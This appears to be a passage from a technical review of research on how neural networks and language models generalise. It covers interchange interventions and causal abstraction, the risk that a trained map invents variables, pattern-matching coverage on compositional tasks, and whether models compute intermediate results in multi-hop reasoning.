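Classes appear before individual differences partly because of how the researchers detect each one. Verbs of the same class share many of the words that follow them, so even counting those words separately for each verb gradually makes the verbs look alike. A learner passes the test for classes when verbs are consistently further from the other class than from their own, however small the distances. To pass the test for individual differences, the distances within a class must reach a fixed threshold. A cautious learner keeps all distances small for a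 long time, so it passes the test for classes first.

Jian and Manning's counting model used a *k* of 0.5, the value at which the simulated learners were evenly split. The two set-ups are too different to compare the values directly, but this does show that the control could establish little, because a more cautious memoriser and a less cautious one can give opposite results.

The reply defeats the argument from learning order, but as Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge, GPT-2 may still learn abstractions early. A better test would use words the model has not seen in training, which a model that only memorises cannot handle. Anand and colleagues ran such a test on BERT with random vectors. They found an abstract representation of grammatical roles early in training, but did not show that the model used it.

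Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the question is well defined. A network that has learned how "give" behaves has already learned much of what "give" has in common with "sell", so it may not represent the class separately. This is a good reason not to infer classes from predictions alone. But the distinction can have a clear meaning inside a network. In Li and Webb's networks, the same change switched the pattern for nearly any words, which could not happen if the networks stored the pattern only as part of what they had learned about each word.

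### Swapping the steps of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a general theory of such interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to explain what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Researchers write down the algorithm they think the network uses and map each variable to some part of the network. They then check whether changing each part has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

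Take a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, so the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two inputs and copy the part that should represent the result for the first pair from one run to the other:

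| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | A A (same) | B C (different) | No |
| Other input | D E (different) | F F (same) | No |
| Original input with the first result swapped | different | different | Yes |

If the network answers "yes" after the swap, it has combined the two results as the algorithm predicts. It can't have just copied an answer, since both inputs lead to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

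It is hard to know which part of the network to swap. In a hand-built network, one unit might compute *x*₁ − *x*₂ and another *x*₂ − *x*₁, both replacing negative results with zero. The two units are equal exactly when *x*₁ and *x*₂ match, so together they represent whether the first pair matches. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units that also represent other things. Researchers therefore often train a map that re-describes a layer's activity in new coordinates, in the hope that a few of them match the variable. They adjust the map until the swaps produce the right answers. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which a rotation was enough to find the algorithm in a trained network, although looking at individual units had failed.

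### A map that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that we can map essentially any algorithm onto any network that solves the task if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that each layer has, for each possible answer, a state that can produce it.

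If a layer's activity still identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and produce an activity that makes the network give that answer. The swap then succeeds every time, but only because the map itself computes the algorithm's answer.

The researchers showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names, which is either ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, swaps in untrained Pythia language models succeeded 100% of the time, although a model with random weights can't do the task. The largest model they tested began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers worked almost perfectly throughout training.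 Results with rotations followed the model's ability much more closely and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. On their view, a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, in the minimal sense that we could control the network with that map, but a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces with one algorithm, the same algorithm should work for pairs of arrows. A map that follows the network's own way of representing things gives us reason to expect this kind of generalization, but an artificial map doesn't. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables located with linear maps to help predict how well models would do on variants of a task.

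They also point out that Sutter and colleagues struggled to learn some of the maps that must exist. But on the task with pairs, this happened with only one of the three algorithms tested, the one that copies the first object and works out everything else in one step. The flexible maps worked nearly perfectly for the other two, which check whether a pair matches.

Another of Sutter and colleagues' experiments gives Geiger and colleagues stronger support. The swaps mostly failed when the test sentences contained only names that the map had not been trained on. So the two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest, and both judge a map by whether it generalises. The test has to be demanding, however, because the flexible maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

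### Simple maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to rotations and other linear functions is only a partial remedy. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network into a variable that the network doesn't have.

Suppose one number inside a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), but no later part of the model uses it. A second number determines the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" then has the state (−1, −0.5), "the woman next to the counter" has the state (1, −0.5), and the model continues both with "is". If we replace only the part of the first state that lies along the diagonal (1, 1) with the same part of the second, both numbers in the first state increase by 1. The state becomes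 (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". This makes it look as if the model makes verbs plural for women, although it never uses gender to choose a verb.

The researchers found such a false variable in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. They also found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B. People who add 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens, and a map seemed to locate this carried one in the model. Replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed the map's two coordinates, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1%. The model therefore hardly seems to need what the map found, although it might have compensated for the loss.

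A plot of the two coordinates also showed a difference between the false variables and a real one, ordinary subject-verb agreement. For agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false variables, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

This problem mostly concerns interventions on selected directions. In the example, copying the whole state would have put (1, −0.5) into the first sentence, and the verb would have stayed singular. Yang and colleagues copied the entire outputs of attention heads and did not train a map to find them, so Sutter and colleagues' two objections don't apply directly to Yang and colleagues' patching results. Both objections do apply to the trained edit in Todd and colleagues' work on algebra with changing letters.

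### What a convincing claim needs

Another limitation of interchange intervention accuracy is that it only compares final answers. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose that an explanation should also match what happens inside the network. Each step of the explanation should predict the network's next internal state, and replacing that part of the network with the step should not change the output. Both conditions should also hold when all the steps so far run in sequence, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is right for 95% of inputs, the whole sequence may be right for only half of them. They note that Nanda and colleagues tested the steps of modular addition individually but not in sequence.

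Together, these disputes suggest the following controls for anyone who claims that a model answers by means of an abstraction:

1. Test the representation on inputs that share neither words nor format with those that revealed it. Otherwise it may be tied to either.
2. Copy it into a prompt that calls for a different rule, and choose the prompts so that neither would normally lead to the predicted answer. This rules out copying the answer.
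3. Repeat the copy between two prompts that follow the same rule. If the effect is just as large, as in Quirke's experiment on clock times, the patch is probably not carrying the rule.
4. Remove the representation, and compare the damage with that from removing equally large random parts of the same layers. Remove likely backups at the same time.
5. If finding the representation required training a map, fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. A high score there means that the map is doing the work.
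6. Check the intermediate steps as well as the answer, both individually and in sequence.

Yang and colleagues ran patching and ablation tests that meet several of these conditions. But neither they nor Wessel varied the layout, so we don't know whether the heads would still carry the rule from a list to a multiple-choice question, where Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors change most.

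## How far can pattern matching alone generalise?

Researchers use patching and ablation to study a network that has already been trained. They can also start from the training data and work out which new cases a network could solve by pattern matching, without a general rule. If the network solves other new cases too, it must have learned something more. Early tests of new combinations could not separate these two kinds of cases because they lacked a precise definition of pattern matching.

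### New combinations of familiar parts

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple commands, and trained recurrent networks to translate them into actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. In each experiment, they kept different commands out of the training data:

| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy |
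|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that take more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier than "jump" because the networks had seen left turns as part of many other commands, such as "walk left", but had seen a jump only after the bare command "jump". In one network, the internal vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 with its nearest neighbour, "look", but no command had a similarity above 0.15 with "jump". When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training data, the best network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Someone who knows what "twice" means would not need any of these to understand "jump twice". The researchers concluded that a lack of evidence that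 "jump" works like "walk" was not the whole explanation, because the network still generalised weakly after eight such examples.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the written working.

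To find out why, they drew each calculation as a graph of steps and counted how often parts of that graph had appeared in training. The parts had appeared more often for problems the models got right, so the researchers suggested that the models match fragments of calculations. But a network that had learned the rule imperfectly would also do better on the steps that appeared most often in training. Another result is harder to explain as imperfect learning. In 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, the written working contained at least one mistake, so those answers can't have come from following the working.

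Dziri and colleagues also argue that small errors add up over a long calculation. But this happens with anything that makes occasional mistakes, including a person who fully understands multiplication, so we can't use it to judge whether a model has learned the rule.

### Training a network to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023) answered their own challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* by training a small transformer on 100,000 miniature languages. In one of them, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous word three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. For each language, the network was given 14 examples and had to carry out new instructions. Word meanings changed between languages, so the network had to infer them from the examples.

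The researchers then gave the same new language to the network and to 25 people. The people followed its rules exactly in 80.7% of their answers, and the network in 82.4%. The network and the people also made similar kinds of mistakes, which is less surprising because the researchers had deliberately put such mistakes into the training data. A version of the method cut the error rate for "jump" in SCAN from 99.27% to 0.22%, but it still failed every time on commands that needed longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works only when a new language resembles the ones in training.

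Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found that new problems have to closely resemble the training data. Their copy of the network got 95.2% of new instructions right on the standard test, but 178 of the test's 200 languages used a combination of rule forms that had already appeared in training. When the researchers lengthened the instructions from two words to eight, all lengths within the range of the training data, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. The network could answer both halves of a two-rule chain correctly and still fail on the whole chain. It also scored 0% on rules whose output was just one of their inputs, a form that had never appeared in training.

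Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines familiar structures and has not abstracted the rules. But its 64.5% accuracy on eight-word instructions is far better than guessing, and people are not perfectly systematic either. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) also objects that good behaviour alone would not explain why a network is systematic or guarantee that it will remain so.

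### Swapping fragments that behave alike

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines pattern matching in a way that leads to testable predictions. By this definition, a learner matches patterns when it swaps one fragment of an input for another that behaved identically in training. Suppose the training data contain the results below. Each row is a pair of tokens, each column is the token that follows, and a question mark means the combination did not appear.

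| Pair | Then P | Then Q | Then R | Then S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 7 | 2 | 5 | ? |
| C D | 7 | 2 | ? | ? |
| E F | 7 | 4 | ? | ? |
| G H | ? | 2 | ? | 6 |

AB and CD gave the same results in both contexts they share, P and Q. A learner can therefore treat them as interchangeable and predict that CD followed by R gives 5. EF matches AB before P but not before Q, so the learner can't swap those two. GH matches AB in the only context they share, but that may be a coincidence.

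Two fragments are functionally *k*-equivalent if they appeared in at least *k* shared contexts and gave the same result in every one. The *k*-coverage of the training data is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from a training example by repeatedly swapping equivalent fragments. In the table, CD followed by R is covered if *k* is 1 or 2, while GH followed by R is covered only if *k* is 1. EF followed by R is never covered, so a learner that relies on swaps has no basis for answering it. Coverage depends only on the data, so researchers can calculate it before training a network.

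### Fifty tokens and ten thousand examples

Chang and colleagues tested this on the two-step task *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *g*(*h*(*a*, *b*), *c*) with 50 tokens, which gives 125,000 possible inputs. They filled in the tables for *h* and *g* at random and let only 70% of the entries in each table appear in training. They trained a network with the GPT-2 architecture from random weights on 10,000 examples, each containing the three input tokens and the answer but not the intermediate token *h*(*a*, *b*).

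One test set contained new combinations of two table entries that had each appeared in training. For *k* = 1, even half as many examples would have covered all of these, but in practice one shared context was not enough for the network. It learned a new combination sooner if more shared contexts supported the swap, and combinations with little support still lagged after very long training. Requiring more evidence is reasonable, because two unrelated pairs agree by chance in about one context in 50, but in two given contexts only about once in 2,500 cases.

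The other test set contained inputs outside the coverage, which needed at least one missing entry. Accuracy on these stayed at about 2%, no better than guessing among 50 tokens, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. This isn't evidence of a weakness in transformers, because the entries of a random table contain no information about each other, and a person or a symbolic program would have had to guess too. The result confirms that the experiment left no other way to generalise, so success on the first test set had to come from swaps.

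### Clusters for an unseen result

Inside the network, pairs that lead to the same intermediate token produced similar vectors, although that token never appeared in the data. Chang and colleagues measured this by subtracting the average similarity between pairs with different intermediate tokens from the average between pairs with the same one. The difference, at the position and layer where it was largest, was 0.28 for inputs with *k* below 3, 0.43 for *k* = 3 and 0.50 for *k* above 3. For inputs outside the coverage, it was 0.00. Interventions on the network's activity confirmed that these clusters of similar vectors help to produce the answer.

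The clusters are abstractions, because two pairs that play the same role produce similar internal states even if they have no tokens in common. The network also composes, since its later layers combine the pair's state with the third token. So pattern matching in this sense is compatible with reasoning with abstractions. It goes well beyond surface resemblance, and it is similar to how the deep networks in Cagnetta and colleagues' study identified synonyms.

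Pattern matching is limited because the network can place a pair in a cluster only after seeing training examples of that pair. The rule "the third word repeats the first", by contrast, applies to any word without further examples. It is therefore more useful to ask what kind of generalisation a network used, and how far that kind can reach, than to ask whether it reasons or matches patterns.

### More data or a larger network?

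Chang and colleagues also prove how many examples a learner needs to cover every new combination of known entries. With *n* tokens, the number grows roughly as

*n*²·⁵ ⁻ ⁰·⁵ᐟᵏ

When the number of tokens doubles, a learner that swaps fragments needs four times as many examples if one shared context is enough (*k* = 1), and about 4.8 times as many if it needs two. For larger *k*, the factor approaches 5.7. The number of possible inputs grows eightfold, so the learner needs a smaller share of them as the number of tokens grows.

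To compare this with real networks, the researchers varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200. They looked for the smallest dataset that let a network get 99% of new combinations right within 100 passes of mastering its training examples. The table gives the exponents they measured:

| Parameters | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| 96 million | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.60 |

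The exponents for two steps are within the predicted range, and using a network more than 20 times as large did not lower them. The exponent for a Mamba network, which doesn't use attention, was also within the range. An exponent measures only how fast the requirement grows, so a larger network might still need somewhat fewer examples for a given number of tokens. Because the tables are random, *h* and *g* have no regularities that extra parameters could help a network find.

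### When a token acts by two routes

Swapping works much less well if one token affects the answer in two ways, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. In their example, *b* helps to determine the intermediate token and also affects the second step directly:

*f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *g*(*h*(*a*, *b*), *b*, *c*)

Suppose a learner sees people's jobs, countries, numbers of children and tax bills, but not their salaries. Job and country determine salary, while salary, country and number of children determine tax. A nurse in Norway and a dentist in Portugal might earn the same but pay different taxes, so the learner can't swap one for the other. It can swap only people from the same country, which leaves much less evidence for each swap.

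As the definition predicts, networks struggled with this task. They didn't fully generalise even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations that could appear, and using 1.5 billion parameters didn't help significantly. After 36,000 passes, one network reached 96%, but it had formed separate clusters for each combination of intermediate token and *b*, rather than a common cluster for each intermediate token. It was as if a salary in Norway and the same salary in Portugal were unrelated.

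These separate clusters may be reasonable given the data. Because the researchers filled in *g* at random, the tax on a salary in Portugal can't be inferred from the tax on the same salary in Norway. We could relabel all the Norwegian salaries without changing any observed tax bill, so nothing in the data favours representing salary the same way across countries. Real tax systems have more in common, and training on them might favour a shared representation. The experiment shows that swapping can't produce a shared representation, but it doesn't show that networks can't learn one from more regular data.

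Writing out the intermediate token should help, because it labels the shared result. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to produce it before the answer, the exponent for three-step tasks fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent, since each written step is a separate one-step problem. On the task with two routes, writing out the steps improved accuracy, but not to the perfect score networks reached on the ordinary two-step task under the same conditions. The clusters also still depended partly on *b*. The researchers suggest that training provides too little evidence that different pairs with the same intermediate token are interchangeable in the second step, because they are interchangeable only when *b* is also the same.

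### Generalising beyond coverage

To succeed outside the coverage, a network must use a regularity that random tables lack. Chang and colleagues name two ways to do this. Property-based generalisation uses a fact about an operation that holds for all its inputs. For example, a network that has learned that order doesn't matter in addition can get 5 + 3 from 3 + 5. Shared-operator generalisation reuses the same operation in different places. If both steps of a two-step task use the same table, a network can learn an entry from the first step and apply it in the second.

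The networks that learned addition modulo 113 clearly generalised beyond their coverage. Adding 5 to two different numbers always gives different results, so no two numbers are interchangeable in that task and the coverage is just the training examples. Nanda and colleagues' network still learned the rest of the addition table, because its rotations use the structure of addition.

Coverage can also explain some failures. Language models that have learned that B is a parent of A often fail to infer that A is a child of B. Chang and colleagues point out that swapping fragments can't produce this inference unless the training data show that the two kinds of statement go together.

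They call their list of mechanisms preliminary, and SCAN suggests a gap in it. "Walk" and "jump" lead to different actions in every command, so they are never functionally equivalent. But a learner could notice that replacing "walk" with "run" always changes the output in the same way, and treat "jump" similarly. This is still a kind of substitution, though the definition excludes it because the output changes. The networks that did so well on random SCAN commands may have relied on it.

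### New sequences that are not new functions

A network can also appear to compose operations when it has only learned the same function described another way. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters, then tested them on new sequences of functions. The functions included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and picking the most common letter. "Direct" networks learned to give only the final result, while "step-by-step" networks also wrote out the intermediate results.

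If we sort the letters of "banana" and then pick the most common one, we get "a", just as we do if we pick the most common letter first and then sort. The two sequences give the same result for every string, so a network that has learned one has already learned the correct outputs for the other. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence.

They first removed it by using six random functions that replaced each letter with another. No two sequences of these functions were equivalent, and direct networks got 0% of the new sequences right, even those with only two functions. Step-by-step networks were nearly perfect. With the ordinary string functions, the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on a minimum share of inputs. They then arranged the data so that either none or all of the test sequences had an equivalent in training. The table shows the accuracy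 of direct networks:

| Minimum agreement | No equivalents in training | Equivalents for all test sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The networks' 84% accuracy without equivalents in the last row need not come from composition. With a threshold of 95%, the training data could still contain a sequence that agreed with the test sequence on 90% of inputs, and a network could get most answers right by carrying out that sequence instead. Except in the first row, accuracy without equivalents stays below the minimum agreement, as we would expect if the networks did this.

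The score of 0% on random functions is harder to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' results. If we treat the function names as tokens, most new sequences of two functions should lie within the coverage, supported by about three shared contexts. However, Pruthi and colleagues trained their networks for only 100 to 200 passes and counted an answer as correct only if the whole output was right. Even so, the result is a reminder that coverage is an upper limit on what swapping can achieve, and that a network won't necessarily reach that limit.

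Performance also depended on module coverage, which is how closely the training and test data match in each function's position and neighbouring functions. For example, a network may fail on a test that puts sorting first if sorting never came first in training. Accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step networks as the functions' positions in the two sets diverged. The "jump" experiment in SCAN had an extreme gap of this kind, because "jump" appeared only by itself in training.

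Composition equivalence affects larger models too. Pruthi and colleagues further trained Llama 3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs that computed the same functions as the test programs, but only slightly when it did not. Replacing the functions' names with random strings made little difference. The researchers don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, because they could not control for other differences between the programs.

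### When scale helps

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, report a more favourable result. Each of their tasks combined a few modules from a larger set, such as three out of 16. They trained multilayer perceptrons on some combinations and tested them on others. Networks generalised better when they were larger and when they trained on more combinations. As the total number of combinations grew, the share needed in training for nearly perfect results shrank.

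The researchers described each task to the network in several ways, including as a set of examples and as a sentence naming the modules. In networks that generalised, a linear classifier could identify the modules from the internal activity, even when the task was described by examples. The same kind of classifier could not identify the modules from the examples themselves. So the networks had turned different descriptions into a similar representation of the modules, although the researchers did not intervene on that representation to check that the networks used it.

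Scale helped only when the training data was suitable. Networks generalised poorly when some modules never appeared in training, or when one group of modules never appeared together with the rest. A few very rare modules also hurt generalisation, though a few very common ones did not. These conditions resemble the module coverage that Pruthi and colleagues measure.

The tasks also differ from Chang and colleagues' in ways that could explain why size made more difference. Redhardt and colleagues combine modules by adding their weights together, so no module takes another's output as its input. Their modules are also continuous functions, so similar inputs give similar results. The researchers prove that a network can represent all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but not that training will find such a solution. It is also unclear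 how to apply their conditions to ordinary text or pictures, where researchers mostly don't know what the modules are and so can't check whether the training data cover them.

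## Do models compute intermediate results when they reason in several steps?

Researchers can look for intermediate results inside a model even when they can't check what its training data cover. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Or the two cities might have appeared together so often in its training data that it goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".

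### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude does both. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers traced the answer in three steps:

1. They trained a substitute for the parts of each layer that process positions separately. It has 30 million features, few of which are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
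2. They ran the substitute on the prompt. They copied the attention patterns from Claude and added a correction wherever the substitute's activity differed from Claude's.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, removed the weak links, and grouped features with related meanings.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that favour the names of capitals. Together these make "Austin" more likely.

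The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it by changing activity inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour capitals, Claude gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and used the "California" features from that run to replace the "Texas" features in the original. Claude answered "Sacramento". A step that finds the capital of whatever state it receives could produce this answer, but a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not.

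The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could separately change the operation (from antonym to synonym), the word (from "small" to "hot") and the language of the answer. Features taken from an English prompt worked in all three languages, although the synonym features had to be six times as active as normal.

Some intermediate results are plans. When Claude continued a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers inserted features for a different word in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.

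### How much do the traces explain?

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even a successful trace captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain an important step in the antonym example, which works by changing where attention heads attend. The Dallas trace therefore shows that Claude can compute an intermediate result, but not how often it does.

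*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closer to measuring this. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts, so the directions don't depend on any particular question. To swap two words, they exchanged the amounts of activity along their directions and left everything else unchanged.

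When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its middle layers represent "spider", although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that representation with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps like this produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

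The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. The researchers therefore swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. Swapping the intermediate results took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

Interventions on a few selected directions can be misleading, as Sutter and colleagues showed with their false variables. The directions Gurnee and colleagues used were at least not fitted to the questions. They also removed the ten strongest directions at each position, across a wide range of layers. As expected, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

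The swaps that failed are harder to interpret. The model may have used a shortcut on those questions, or it may have represented the intermediate result in a way the method can't detect. For example, the method has only one direction per token, and many names take several tokens.

A model can also represent an intermediate result without using it for the task. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Claude represented "Spanish" in both tasks but needed that representation only for the question about authors.

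When Opus 4.5 did a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the strongest candidate was first 21, then 42 a little later, and finally the answer, 49, in the last layers. Patching confirmed that the model used these values at those depths.

### Recalling two facts

A question like the one about Dallas is a two-hop task, because the answer requires an unstated intermediate result. Early studies disagreed about how well language models do such tasks without writing out the steps, partly because it was difficult to rule out shortcuts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. The best models combined the facts 80%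 of the time when the intermediate result was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned through further training, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So a model that has learned two facts can fail to combine them, even if it can combine others.

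Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) suggested a reason in *Hopping Too Late*. A model often works out the intermediate result, but too late for the remaining layers to use it. In the same year, Boshi Wang and colleagues studied the problem by training small transformers on artificial facts. They kept training long after the networks had fitted the data, and the networks became able to answer new questions after a long delay, as in modular addition.

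### When the second fact is in the wrong layers

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted Wang's artificial facts to find out when the ability fails. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts, which we can imagine as statements like "Ada's boss is Ben" and "Ben's home is Oslo". They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions, such as where Ada's boss lives. These questions used only 95% of the facts, so the other 5% appeared in training only on their own.

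The table shows how the network did on new two-hop questions. The last column is for a modified network described below.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Perfect, after a delay | 100% |
| Seen only on its own | Used in two-hop training | Improved later in training | 97% |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 97% |
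| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network thus failed whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own in training, even though it had learned all the facts and had learned to answer thousands of similar questions.

The network completed the first hop correctly, computing "Ben" from "Ada's boss" by the fifth layer. The researchers replaced the activity representing "Ben" with the activity for "Ben" from a different fact, such as "Cara's brother is Ben". Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong, but as accuracy on new questions rose, the answer more often stayed correct. The network had learned to represent Ben in the same way whichever fact led to him, which makes this representation an abstraction.

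The second hop fails because of where the network stores its facts. When the question is where Ben lives, the lower layers retrieve "Oslo" and the upper layers only have to turn it into the output. But when the question is where Ada's boss lives, "Ben" is not available until the fifth layer, so the upper layers have to retrieve "Oslo" themselves. They learn to do this only for facts that came second in a training question, so the network in effect has to learn such facts twice, once in its lower layers and once in its upper layers.

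This account suggests two remedies, and both worked. The researchers trained the upper layers on the missing facts, supplying "Ben" in the form the lower layers would normally deliver. They also built a looped transformer, in which the lower and upper halves of the network share their weights, so that the second half could look up facts the first half had learned. On real facts from Wikidata, an online database, looped networks answered 74 to 79% of the questions where only the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop example, and 62 to 66% where neither fact had.

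The failure also fits Chang and colleagues' idea of coverage. "Ada's boss" and "Cara's brother" each give "Ben" on their own, so a learner can swap one for the other. But no such swap produces a question whose second fact appeared only by itself.

Looping doesn't solve the problem in general. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested a harder case, where the intermediate entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. Both a standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of these questions. The researchers then designed looped networks that pass the intermediate entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only on the answers. But when the researchers trained them to predict every token, as language models do, accuracy rose and then fell. By then, the networks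 could still recall both facts but had become worse at the second hop.

### How many steps can current models do silently?

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models reason with facts from memory and with facts from the prompt. They used chains of facts from Wikidata to create questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning switched off. For questions from memory, they used only chains whose facts the model could recall individually. For questions from the prompt, they gave everything an invented name and added 16 irrelevant chains, so the model couldn't rely on memory or guess by association.

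When the facts were in the prompt, all three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. The models can combine facts, so the difficulty must involve recalling them. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because attention can fetch a fact from the prompt in any layer, while a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

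Models also struggle with some multi-step tasks when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave three models a list of the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes. The models nearly always named a neighbour of a given node correctly, but named a node exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. The two-step task requires choosing among several unlabelled connections and excluding direct neighbours.

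Multi-step reasoning is hard to learn when the model doesn't write out the steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small transformers on questions with two to four steps, or hops. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens of public text and tested on birth years. When no other text came before the question, every model recalled a person's birth year at least 99% of the time. On the simplest two-hop version, only transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, and most models scored close to chance. When 500 tokens of unrelated text came first, even the largest models lost most of their advantage over chance.

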